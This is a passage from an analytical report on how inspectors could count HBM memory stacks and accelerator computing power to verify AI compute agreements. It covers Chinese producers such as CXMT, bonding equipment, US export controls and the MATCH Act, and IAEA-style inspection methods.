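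If 2 million of the 4 million Hoppers were H200s, the Hoppers would carry 442 million GB of memory in total. If only 1.3 million were, the total would be 399 million GB, or 10% less.

Epoch AI also tested how much its total depends on which version of each chip it assumes, since some versions have different bandwidths. The test gave a narrow 90% interval of 68 million to 75 million TB/s, but it doesn't cover mistakes that affect the whole chip count, such as a price that is wrong in every quarter. If Epoch AI's 15% underestimate of Blackwell shipments carried over, its figure for Blackwell's bandwidth would be about 15% too low.

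Memory is harder to count than arithmetic for an outsider who starts from accelerator sales. The memory count has all the errors of the chip count it depends on, plus its own. An arithmetic count doesn't need the split between H100s and H200s, because both have the same rated speed. A memory count that doesn't depend on a chip count would have to come from the memory makers' production records, since their revenue gives only a total in dollars.

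### From memory to computing speed

The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five HBM stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H200 therefore has 76% more memory but the same rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's disclosure of 4 million Hoppers is enough to calculate their total computing speed, but their total memory could range from 320 million GB, if all were H100s, to 564 million GB, if all were H200s.

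The same problem arises when estimating computing speed from a quantity of memory. The table shows how many accelerators a manufacturer could equip with 1 million GB of HBM, and their combined 16-bit computing speed.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips from 1 million GB | H100-equivalents from 1 million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7,090 | 7,090 |
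| MI325X | 256 GB | 3,910 | 5,130 |

The same amount of memory corresponds to 2.4 times as much computing speed in H100s as in MI325Xs. Counting stacks instead of gigabytes would reduce the gap between the H100 and H200 from 76% to 20%, but no unit of memory would eliminate it.

Producers could exploit this if only one of the two quantities were limited. A country with a fixed allowance of gigabytes could get 76% more arithmetic by building H100s instead of H200s, while one with a fixed allowance of arithmetic could get 76% more memory by building H200s instead of H100s. Limiting both memory and arithmetic would prevent this.

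The amount of memory per chip is also changing. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that demand for HBM in custom AI chips, such as Google's, will grow 35-fold between 2024 and 2028. It also forecasts that memory per chip will increase almost fivefold by 2028. If both forecasts start from 2024, the number of chips would grow about sevenfold. A memory count would show the 35-fold increase but not how much of it came from more chips.

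Some accelerators don't use HBM. The American companies Groq and Cerebras have built chips around SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM stores much less data in the same area, as SemiAnalysis notes, so a large model needs many such chips or very large ones. Nvidia's gaming processors, which some AI developers use, have ordinary graphics memory. A memory count would miss all of these chips, which an arithmetic count could include, although Epoch AI's database leaves them out.

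### The two counts on five points

| | HBM | Accelerator arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Producers to audit | Three for 97% of HBM wafers | One, TSMC, for about 90% of advanced logic |
| Standard unit | Gigabytes, with no rule for number formats | Operations per second, with rules for formats, sparsity and disabled circuits |
| Use outside AI | Little for stacks, much more for DRAM wafers | Little for accelerators, most of the output for logic wafers |
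| Records available | Detailed supplier records, mostly secret | Sales disclosures, published ratings and export applications |
| Link to capability | Mainly the speed and scale of running models | Mainly the speed of training them |

US export rules already require companies to calculate accelerator arithmetic, which gives it a head start over memory in record-keeping. Applicants for licences to export AI chips must add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in each item, according to the regulations published by CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) limited the chips a buyer could receive each year to a combined TPP of 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s. The Commerce Department later said it would rescind the wider set of controls that included this exception, according to Willkie Farr &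 Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a law firm's briefing, but the exception still shows that a government can write an annual limit on arithmetic into law.

But these records cover only exports. An agreement would also need figures for accelerators that stay in the country where they were made or packaged. The memory makers' production records have no such gap, but they are mostly secret.

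How well a count of memory or arithmetic tracks capability depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. According to the Institute for Progress, computing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference (running a finished model). The H200 is about 32% faster than Huawei's 910C in arithmetic and has 50% more bandwidth, so its advantage is larger for inference than for training. Some training methods also involve a lot of inference, because they require the model to generate large amounts of text.

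Arithmetic is also easier than memory to connect to existing laws. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. At their full 16-bit rating, 1,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform that many operations, and real training would take longer because no system runs at its full rating all the time. Even this rough estimate can't be made from a total in gigabytes.

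A count of accelerators shows only how much arithmetic they could do. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own reports of how much computing they used. Chips that securely record their own operations would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. A memory count has the same weakness as an accelerator count, since it doesn't show what anyone used the memory for.

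US regulators use both measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes chips eligible for case-by-case export review only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, defines this bandwidth as the combined rate between the chip and its DRAM. The MI325X reaches 99% of the arithmetic limit and 92% of the bandwidth limit.

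The rule also requires independent laboratories to test samples of the chips before export to confirm their TPP, bandwidth and amount of memory in the package. An inspectorate could use the same procedure to count both memory and arithmetic. But the rule limits the total going to China by the number of units of each product, so it doesn't have to add different products together, as an agreement covering all accelerators would.

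The case for counting arithmetic is strongest when the purpose is to limit training and inspectors can work at the packaging plants. There they would see nearly every high-end accelerator outside China's domestic supply chain, and they could settle each one's rating with laboratory tests. Counting arithmetic also covers chips without HBM, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already uses it as the main measure. The parties could settle the disputes over formats by publishing a table of ratings and updating it for each new chip.

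Counting memory is more useful than counting arithmetic when inspectors don't know about every accelerator or don't trust the ratings. A company could hide a new processor or understate its speed, but if the processor needed HBM, the company would still have to get the stacks from somewhere, and an inspector could trace them without knowing the processor's design. Memory has also become the largest cost in an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 (60% to 67%, counting only uncertainty in memory costs). Because HBM was also in short supply, a company making accelerators in secret would have had to make a large, expensive purchase of a scarce part. Inspectors therefore have good reason to count memory alongside arithmetic, as a check on whether a country has declared all its accelerators.

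## New suppliers and Chinese bonding tools

The checks described so far rely on records that a foreign inspector might be able to see: the three suppliers' accounts, TSMC's deliveries and the bonder vendors' sales. China is building an HBM industry that leaves few such records. Its main company is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which the city of Hefei helped set up in 2016 and which now ranks fourth in the world in DRAM.

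CXMT is far smaller in HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), puts its share of the world's HBM wafers at 1% in 2025. CXMT's 10% revenue share in the second quarter of 2026 is for all DRAM, although The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, gives it soon after the other three companies' shares of HBM.

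### What CXMT makes and what it has only sampled

A memory maker first sends samples to customers. It may then make a small trial run, which the industry calls risk production, before they approve the product. Volume production comes last. News reports about CXMT often fail to distinguish these stages.

In February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, CXMT was manufacturing second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. It had reportedly decided to skip a generation and develop HBM3. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relayed a Korean report that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and other designers and planned to mass-produce the memory in 2026. But in June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 steadily and having more trouble with twelve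 layers. They saw a growing chance that it would drop HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production and said mass production could begin in 2027. Reuters' sources said in October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. The reports are consistent if the small quantities were trial runs and the limited production is the first HBM3E for sale.

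| Producer and product | Latest reported stage | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, second-generation HBM | In production | February 2026 |
| CXMT, eight-layer HBM3 | Supply not yet stable | June 2026 |
| CXMT, HBM3E | Samples and trial runs | October 2026 |
| Huawei, its own HBM designs | Announced, with the manufacturer uncertain | February 2026 |
| XMC, hybrid-bonded stacks | In development | January 2026 |

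Neither Wang and colleagues nor Reuters names a new HBM producer outside China.

The companies testing CXMT's HBM3E include Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. If the tests go well, they could use it in commercial products in 2027. Wang and colleagues expect only Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to adopt CXMT's memory, and think Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it.

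One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. An inspector who multiplied the number of CXMT's HBM3E stacks by the bandwidth of SK Hynix's HBM3E would therefore get too high a total. The total could instead be too low if Huawei and CXMT build custom HBM outside the JEDEC standards to make up for slower memory, as Wang and colleagues expect. An inspector would have to measure the bandwidth of Chinese stacks, because the name of the generation isn't a reliable guide to it.

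### Who does the stacking

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make and stack their own memory dies. In China, one company may make the dies and another may stack them. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT has worked for some time with packaging companies such as Tongfu Microelectronics. They say it is unclear whether CXMT's stacks use mass reflow or thermocompression with a film.

Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (XMC), which belongs to China's largest flash memory maker, YMTC, is adapting YMTC's hybrid bonding technology to stack DRAM dies into HBM. Tom's Hardware reported in January that XMC had bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month but was still developing its TSV process. XMC doesn't make suitable DRAM dies, so it would need to get them from a company such as CXMT.

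Because of this division of labour, an inspector should look to the packaging companies for the number of finished stacks and to CXMT for the number of good dies it sends out. The inspector could check these records against each other, much as TSMC's base-die records can be used to check SK Hynix's. But both sets of records would be in China, and the Chinese government could influence all the companies that keep them.

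### How many stacks China makes

AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million "dies" for 2026 is enough for about 600,000 accelerators if "dies" refers to stacks, but only about 77,000 if it refers to individual dies in eight-layer stacks.

The same article is inconsistent about packaging losses. It calculates that the Samsung stacks Chinese companies stockpiled before the 2024 export controls would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. This figure divides 13 million stacks by the eight in each accelerator and makes no allowance for failed packages. At the 70% packaging yield the article uses for Chinese production, the stockpile would supply only about 1.1 million.

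Wang and colleagues' wafer estimates allow a separate check on the 7 million. They believe that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, out of a total of 265,000, and expect about 30,000 out of 350,000 at the end of 2026. For eight-layer HBM3, they assume that 35% of the dies work and that 70% of the assembled stacks work. If each wafer holds 500 dies, as in the example factory:

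stacks per wafer = 500 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ 8 ≈ 15

The example factory gets about 46 eight-layer stacks from the same wafer. The total for the year depends on how CXMT goes from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. The table shows three ways to calculate it and the two readings of AI Frontiers' figure, all assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield.

| Basis of the estimate for 2026 | Stacks | Accelerators |
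|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers' 7 million, read as stacks | 7.0 million | 610,000 |
| 30,000 wafers in every month | 5.5 million | 480,000 |
| Steady growth from 5,000 to 30,000 | 3.2 million | 280,000 |
| Steady growth, with five months from wafer to finished chip | 1.7 million | 150,000 |
| AI Frontiers' 7 million, read as dies | 0.9 million | 77,000 |

With steady growth and no delay, CXMT would need an overall yield of 53% to make 7 million stacks. Wang and colleagues' assumptions imply about 25%, and Reuters' sources put the yield for HBM3E at 20% to 30%. So 7 million stacks is probably too high, even though AI Frontiers' arithmetic shows that it meant stacks. The estimate that allows for the delay seems the most realistic of the five, but it could also be too high because CXMT may not be using all the capacity it has set aside for HBM.

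The two yield figures agree, but they may not measure the same thing. Reuters defines yield as the share of chips from a production line that meet specifications, which could refer to the whole process or only the stacking. If 20% to 30% is the stack yield and only 35% of the dies work, the overall yield is 7% to 10.5%. With 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT could be making between 130,000 and 560,000 stacks, depending on which yield the sources meant.

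A wafer count also overstates China's share of HBM output. By the end of 2026, 30,000 wafers would be 6% to 8% of the world's HBM wafers, if the September estimates for the other three suppliers still hold. But at these yields, a CXMT wafer supplies about a third as many working dies in finished stacks as one from the example factory, so China's share of the memory would be closer to 2% or 3%.

An error in the assumed yield miscounts more stacks as the industry grows. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, or 12% of the world's supply. At an overall yield of 25%, 100,000 wafers a month would make about 18 million eight-layer stacks in a year. At the 70% that Reuters' sources attribute to SK Hynix, they would make more than 52 million. With the packaging losses assumed in the table, the additional stacks would be enough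 for about 3 million accelerators, and CXMT could make them without a new factory or more wafers.

### Why Chinese accelerators don't reveal the answer

An outsider could try to work backwards from the accelerators that Chinese companies sell:

stacks made in China = stacks used in accelerators − foreign stacks used + increase in unused Chinese stacks

The second term is hard to estimate. Chinese designers have been using the stockpile of Samsung memory, and nobody outside the companies knows how much is left. More foreign memory has also arrived since the controls began. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung stacks to very simple processors. The products appeared legal because the controls covered HBM sold on its own but not HBM already in a chip. Buyers in China could then remove the memory.

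SemiAnalysis later judged that this particular trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. But Wang and colleagues believe some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 in June 2026 through foreign offices, partner companies and packaging firms in third countries. Reuters' sources said memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the usual price.

An analyst who overlooked a million smuggled stacks would overestimate Chinese production by a million. Based on the table above, that error could be more than half of CXMT's actual output.

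Accelerator prices are weak evidence that Chinese HBM output is small. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. Companies with plenty of domestic HBM would have had less reason to raise prices. But demand for accelerators in China is growing quickly, so memory could be scarce even if CXMT were making several million stacks a year.

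### Chinese toolmakers

China still imports much of the equipment for making HBM, but Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace those imports. The reports have more detail on the tools these companies are developing than on the tools factories use.

| Company | Equipment | Evidence of use in HBM production |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | Hybrid bonders for joining DRAM dies | Reportedly developed, with no confirmed production use |
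| U-Precision | Packaging equipment, type unclear | Unclear whether it supplies any for HBM commercially |
| Naura | Machines to etch TSVs, deposit films and clean wafers | Reportedly on offer, but unclear whether CXMT has approved them |

Naura has about 30% of the Chinese market for etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware, so it has experience with large factories. Its machines could replace the imported TSV tools that an inspector would otherwise use to measure HBM capacity, though they don't stack dies. Tom's Hardware found no indication of how close any of this equipment was to being ready for mass production. It gives no alignment accuracy or placement rate for Maxwell's bonder and names no Chinese maker of TC bonders.

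A US bill lists another toolmaker, Piotech, as one of fifteen Chinese companies helping to produce advanced chips. The listing shows that members of Congress take the company seriously, but it is not evidence that a memory factory uses its bonders.

### How few bonders CXMT needs

Even if the placement rates of bonders in China were known, CXMT's low die yield would make a bonder count almost useless for now. At the end of 2026, 30,000 wafers a month with 500 dies each and a die yield of 35% would supply about 5.3 million good dies a month. By the earlier estimates, a TC-NCF bonder places 288,000 to 576,000 dies a month, so CXMT and its partners would need only about 9 to 18 of them. If they use mass reflow and SK Hynix's productivity claims apply to the bonder, 2 to 6 would be enough.

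Hanmi could have sold nine bonders in one order without having to disclose it. It had Chinese customers, and TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed an unconfirmed Chinese report from May 2025 that Hanmi had told them it would stop shipping TC bonders. The report doesn't include the number of machines these customers already had. An inspector with Hanmi's complete sales records could find that number, but would still have to account for every other vendor, second-hand machines and the bonders that Chinese packaging companies bought for processors.

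Bonders are harder to count when the work is spread across several companies. If five packaging companies shared CXMT's dies, each would need only two to four TC-NCF bonders, which could sit among similar machines that join memory to processors. An inspector who visited only the largest company would see a fifth of the stacking. All five would still depend on CXMT for dies with TSVs, so the dies leaving its factories would be easier to count than the bonders.

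### Bonding whole wafers

A switch to wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding would change the calculation itself. The number of placements would no longer give the number of stacks, because a wafer bonder joins hundreds of dies at once:

working stacks ≈ wafer joins × dies per wafer × (die yield)^layers ÷ layers

This ignores bonding failures and assumes that defects occur independently and that the machine adds one memory wafer at a time to a wafer of base dies. If the machine made ten joins an hour and each wafer held 500 dies, it would join 5,000 dies an hour, five to ten times as many as a TC-NCF bonder places. An inspector who counted it as one ordinary tool would set the upper limit much too low.

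At present, low die yields are a strong deterrent to wafer bonding. At CXMT's modelled die yield of 35%, only about one in 4,400 eight-layer wafer-bonded stacks would contain no bad dies. At a yield of 80%, about 17% of stacks would have none. The die yield has to reach about 92% before half the stacks work, unless the producer can repair faulty dies or design the stack to bypass them. CXMT therefore has a strong reason to test its dies and stack only the good ones. Wafer bonding will seriously distort the count only if China's DRAM yields improve a great deal or a producer is willing to waste most of its wafers.

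XMC may be an early test, but Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether XMC's 3,000 wafers a month are memory wafers or finished wafers of eight-layer stacks, or whether XMC bonds single dies or whole wafers. If they are memory wafers, they would make about 46,000 stacks a month at CXMT's modelled yields, with the good dies bonded individually. If they are finished wafers, the line would use 24,000 memory wafers a month, almost as many as CXMT is expected to have for all its HBM.

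### Export controls on the tools

The US export rule of December 2024, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers both HBM and the equipment for making it.

The rule restricts the memory itself by its memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that sales to China need a licence above 3.3, and that the US government refuses these licences by default. SK Hynix's HBM4, at 2,048 GB/s and about 141 square millimetres, has a density of 14.5. HBM2 falls below the limit, so foreign companies can still sell it to Chinese buyers who don't use it for AI.

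The new equipment controls cover advanced machines for making TSVs. They apply even to foreign tools that contain a chip made with American equipment, which in practice means almost every tool. Exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries are exempt. Exports from South Korea and Singapore are not, so the controls can apply to Hanmi's and ASMPT's machines if those machines are on the list.

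AI Frontiers reports that hybrid bonding equipment isn't under export controls. CSIS's summary of the controls highlights TSV tools and doesn't mention bonders, which fits that claim, but it leaves out much of the full list of controlled equipment. The gap would matter most for CXMT, which was left off the Commerce Department's Entity List. Being added would have made most purchases from American companies very difficult. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's exclusion to lobbying by Japan on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by Rhodium Group, lists XMC among 16 organisations that face restrictions on a wider range of foreign equipment.

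If foreign vendors may legally sell hybrid bonders to CXMT, that helps an inspector, because Besi, the leading vendor, would know what it had delivered. A ban might slow CXMT down, but it would also push the company towards smugglers and domestic toolmakers, whose sales no foreign government can see. A government that wants both to limit Chinese production and to count it therefore faces a trade-off.

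### The MATCH Act

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in June 2026 that the US government had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024. In Congress, the House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and give allied governments 150 days to match them before the United States extended its own rules to their companies.

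The House received the MATCH Act on 2 April, and its Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July, supporters moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on chip sales, and the Chinese government denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By early December, the act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly improved their chances, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

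The original text would ban sales to China of all machines for etching and filling TSVs, whatever their performance. It doesn't name bonders but could still stop many bonder sales, because it also sets a policy of refusing licences for almost any equipment going to certain facilities. These include CXMT's factories and any plant that manufactures at CXMT's direction, which could cover a packaging company stacking CXMT's dies. They also include Chinese toolmakers' facilities, so a company such as Maxwell could lose access to foreign components.

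Congress has changed the bill since then. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that an amendment had removed the ban on machines for etching at very low temperatures and left only immersion lithography under a nationwide ban. That would mean the ban on TSV tools had gone too, but the article doesn't list those tools among the bill's original targets, so its account may be incomplete.

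The most important change for counting is to the rules on maintenance. American toolmakers may not service advanced equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. The original bill would have banned this work by requiring the United States to refuse permission for it. According to Eastland, the companies will instead have to apply for permission. The US government would learn from the applications which machines are where and whether they are running. A ban would have ended the service visits and this source of information.

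### What outsiders could still check

Imported equipment remains the best source of evidence on Chinese capacity. CXMT uses stockpiled lithography machines from ASML and tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Those vendors' sales records can be used to set an upper bound on how many DRAM wafers it can process. The bound is very loose for HBM, because CXMT's total capacity at the end of 2026 should be about 12 times what it devotes to HBM. Records of imported TSV tools would give a much tighter bound, until Naura's machines replace those tools.

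AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 but would then struggle to expand. Wang and colleagues nevertheless forecast that its HBM capacity will almost double in 2028. If CXMT grows that fast and foreign vendors have sold it no more equipment, either Chinese tools work well or smuggling is extensive. An inspectorate would then learn, perhaps a year too late, that its records of imported tools no longer gave an upper limit on CXMT's HBM output.

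CXMT has applied to sell shares in Shanghai, and its application was under final review in June 2026. Its filings indicate that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM. Total revenue was about $8.6 billion, so HBM earned at most about $86 million. At $200 per stack, roughly what Samsung's stockpiled memory cost, that is at most about 430,000 stacks. Steady growth to 5,000 wafers a month over the year would have produced about 460,000 stacks, a similar number. The two figures are not independent, though, because Wang and colleagues used the filings in their wafer estimate.

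This limit is also getting weaker. Wang and colleagues believe that CXMT's revenue could exceed $50 billion in 2026, mostly because of higher DRAM prices. One percent of $50 billion would pay for 2.5 million stacks at the same price, so CXMT could truthfully report the same 99% while selling nearly six times as much HBM. The filings would also leave out any stacks that CXMT made but didn't sell. CXMT's prospectus doesn't mention HBM or any project to expand it, and the company has a reason to avoid the subject while Congress is considering tighter controls.

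The accounts of companies around CXMT's main factory could confirm that production is growing, but HBM would be hard to separate from the much larger volume of ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues describe two packaging and testing companies next door, one of which gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT, and a plant on the site that supplies most of its gases.

Yields improve slowly, which gives other countries some time. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and by late 2026 it was still losing at least 70% of what it made. Tom's Hardware expects all-new Chinese equipment to slow progress further, especially if factories lack good inspection and testing machines. A secret production line would have the same problems and fewer experienced engineers. It would need several times as many wafers as an established supplier to make the same number of stacks.

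Ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and a higher profit margin, so a purely commercial company would make little HBM, but Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT to make more. Yields can also improve quickly once engineers find the main faults, as Samsung's did with HBM4. CXMT's yields are starting much lower and may take longer to improve, but a similar improvement would add millions of stacks a year before any change appeared in foreign toolmakers' records.

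## How accurate a count must be and what inspection adds

A small error in the world total can hide a very large error about one country. Suppose the world makes 100 million stacks in a year, and one country makes 5 million of them. If outsiders think that country made only 2.5 million, they will put the world total at 97.5 million. Their world total is off by 2.5%, but their figure for the country is off by 50%. If the other figures are right:

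error in world total = country's share of output × error in country's figure

The same arithmetic makes it hard to estimate a small producer's output by subtraction. To get within 10% of this country's output, outsiders would need to keep the combined error in all the other figures to at most 0.5% of world supply. The plausible range for Epoch AI's 2025 residual, from nothing to about a fifth of world supply, is about twenty times too wide.

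An agreement would limit each party separately, so the national figures matter most, and their quality varies. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, but for Huawei it combines other analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by 50% on how many chips Huawei made in 2025. The evidence is better for Cambricon, whose annual report for 2025 gives the total number of units it made and sold.

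### Deeper cuts need better counts

Suppose two governments agree to destroy 90% of their AI chips. If inspectors fail to find 5% of one side's original stock, that side keeps 15% instead of 10%, or half as much again as the agreement allows. (If the 90% applied only to the chips that inspectors had counted, it would keep 14.5%.) An annual limit on HBM works the same way, with a hidden production line in place of the hidden chips:

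excess over the limit = uncounted share ÷ share the agreement allows

| Agreed cut | Share allowed | Share kept if 5% is uncounted | Excess over the limit | Uncounted share that gives a 10% excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a freeze) | 100% | 105% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 500% | 0.1% |

An estimate accurate enough to verify a freeze could be useless for verifying a deep cut. A limit on production does not cover the memory a country already has, so inspectors would need an opening inventory that included unused stacks, such as whatever remains of China's stockpile of Samsung memory.

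The tolerance may need to be a fixed amount rather than a percentage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses fixed amounts. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what one weapon requires. For plutonium this is 8 kg, however large the country's nuclear industry is.

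An HBM inspectorate could decide how accurate its count must be from the smallest cluster of accelerators that would worry the parties. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Ten thousand H100s contain 50,000 HBM stacks. At the example factory's yields, the wafer estimates for SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron imply 124 million to 159 million twelve-layer stacks a year, so 50,000 is less than 0.05% of their annual output. A 1% error in the annual count would amount to enough stacks for roughly 250,000 to 320,000 H100s.

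No estimate from public information is nearly that accurate. Even if the parties cared only about clusters of 100,000 H100s, they would have to detect a loss of 0.3% to 0.4% of the three suppliers' output. They would also need to revise the fixed amount regularly. Critics of the IAEA's quantities say a weapon could need only an eighth to a half as much material, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing power needed for dangerous AI to fall as algorithms improve.

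### What inspectors could check at a memory plant

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on accelerators and data centres, but many of its methods would also work at a memory plant.

| Measure | What it could detect | Access it needs | What a hidden line could evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of wafers and stacks | Figures that contradict each other | Production and test data | All of it, by declaring nothing |
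| Matching with base-die and packaging records | Undeclared stacks and false layer counts | Records of the foundry and packaging company | The match, by using its own base dies and packaging |
| Bonder registry | Missing, moved or modified machines | Vendors' records and plant visits | The registry, by using unregistered machines |
| Chain of custody | Stacks lost or replaced between plants | Shipping records, warehouses and samples | The records, by never shipping through declared plants |
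| Cameras and seals | Use of idle machines or removal of stored stacks | Permanent equipment in the plant | Any camera, by operating somewhere else |
| Inspectors | False counts, false scrap and dummy equipment | Entry to the production floor at short notice | Visits, unless inspectors may go to undeclared sites |

A false declaration can still be useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Baker cites Syria, which said it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, although the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. A memory maker that hid some of its stacks would have to invent matching figures for wafers, base dies, test results and scrap.

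The IAEA has a method for checking deliveries that would suit base dies. Nuclear plants must declare certain materials when they arrive and hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. If a memory plant had to follow the same rule for base-die wafers, it couldn't use a delivery before inspectors had a chance to count it. If the memory company makes its own base dies, inspectors would have to count the wafers as they left its production line.

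Inspectors at the packaging plant would have to count failed packages as well as finished accelerators. Suppose a plant receives a million stacks and puts eight in each package. If 80% of the packages work, it makes 100,000 accelerators and 25,000 failed packages. It could hide 12,500 working accelerators by claiming a yield of 70%, unless inspectors asked to see the failed packages.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because secret factories will become easier to build if violations need less computing power. For HBM, a registry could list each bonder's serial number, model, number of heads and location. Vendors would report deliveries, and owners would report when they moved, modified or scrapped a machine. The registry would give a loose upper limit on production, but it might be more useful for finding hidden plants, because investigators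 could search for any bonder that had disappeared from its registered address.

Chinese toolmakers would have to report their deliveries too, and inspectors would need access to their factories to check the reports. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that strengthens the IAEA's powers, is a nuclear precedent. Countries that join it must report factories that make relevant equipment, such as centrifuges, even if they handle no nuclear material.

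**Chain of custody.** Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate this check as weak on its own, because companies can forge documents, and physical inspections as highly effective. But inspectors can be fooled. A 2026 US indictment accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to replace equipment already in China. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

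A dummy stack would be easier to make than a dummy server, since a company could simply use stacks that had failed testing. Inspectors would therefore have to test a random sample electrically. If a fraction f of a large stock is false and they test n stacks:

chance of finding at least one false stack ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the stacks are false, testing 230 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, and testing 299 gives a 95% chance. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection when it checks the most sensitive nuclear material. If only 0.1% are false, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 tests. The number of stacks in the warehouse makes little difference to these figures, so sampling is practical even for a company that ships millions of stacks a month.

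The IAEA puts cameras and tamper-evident seals on stored material so that inspectors don't have to remeasure it at every visit. In a memory plant, these would work best on things that shouldn't move or run, such as unsold stock and bonders idled by a production limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity consumption to confirm that a chip factory has shut down. Neither would show whether a plant still making ordinary DRAM had stopped one of its lines.

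Checking what leaves the plant would be much less effective for memory stacks than it was for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed about 30 monitors at certain missile assembly plants, where they checked any outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile. A stack of SK Hynix's HBM4 takes up only about 0.11 cubic centimetres. Fifty thousand of them, as many stacks as 10,000 H100s contain, would take up about 5.5 litres without packaging and fit in a backpack. Inspectors would therefore have to account for stacks inside the plant, before anyone could carry them out.

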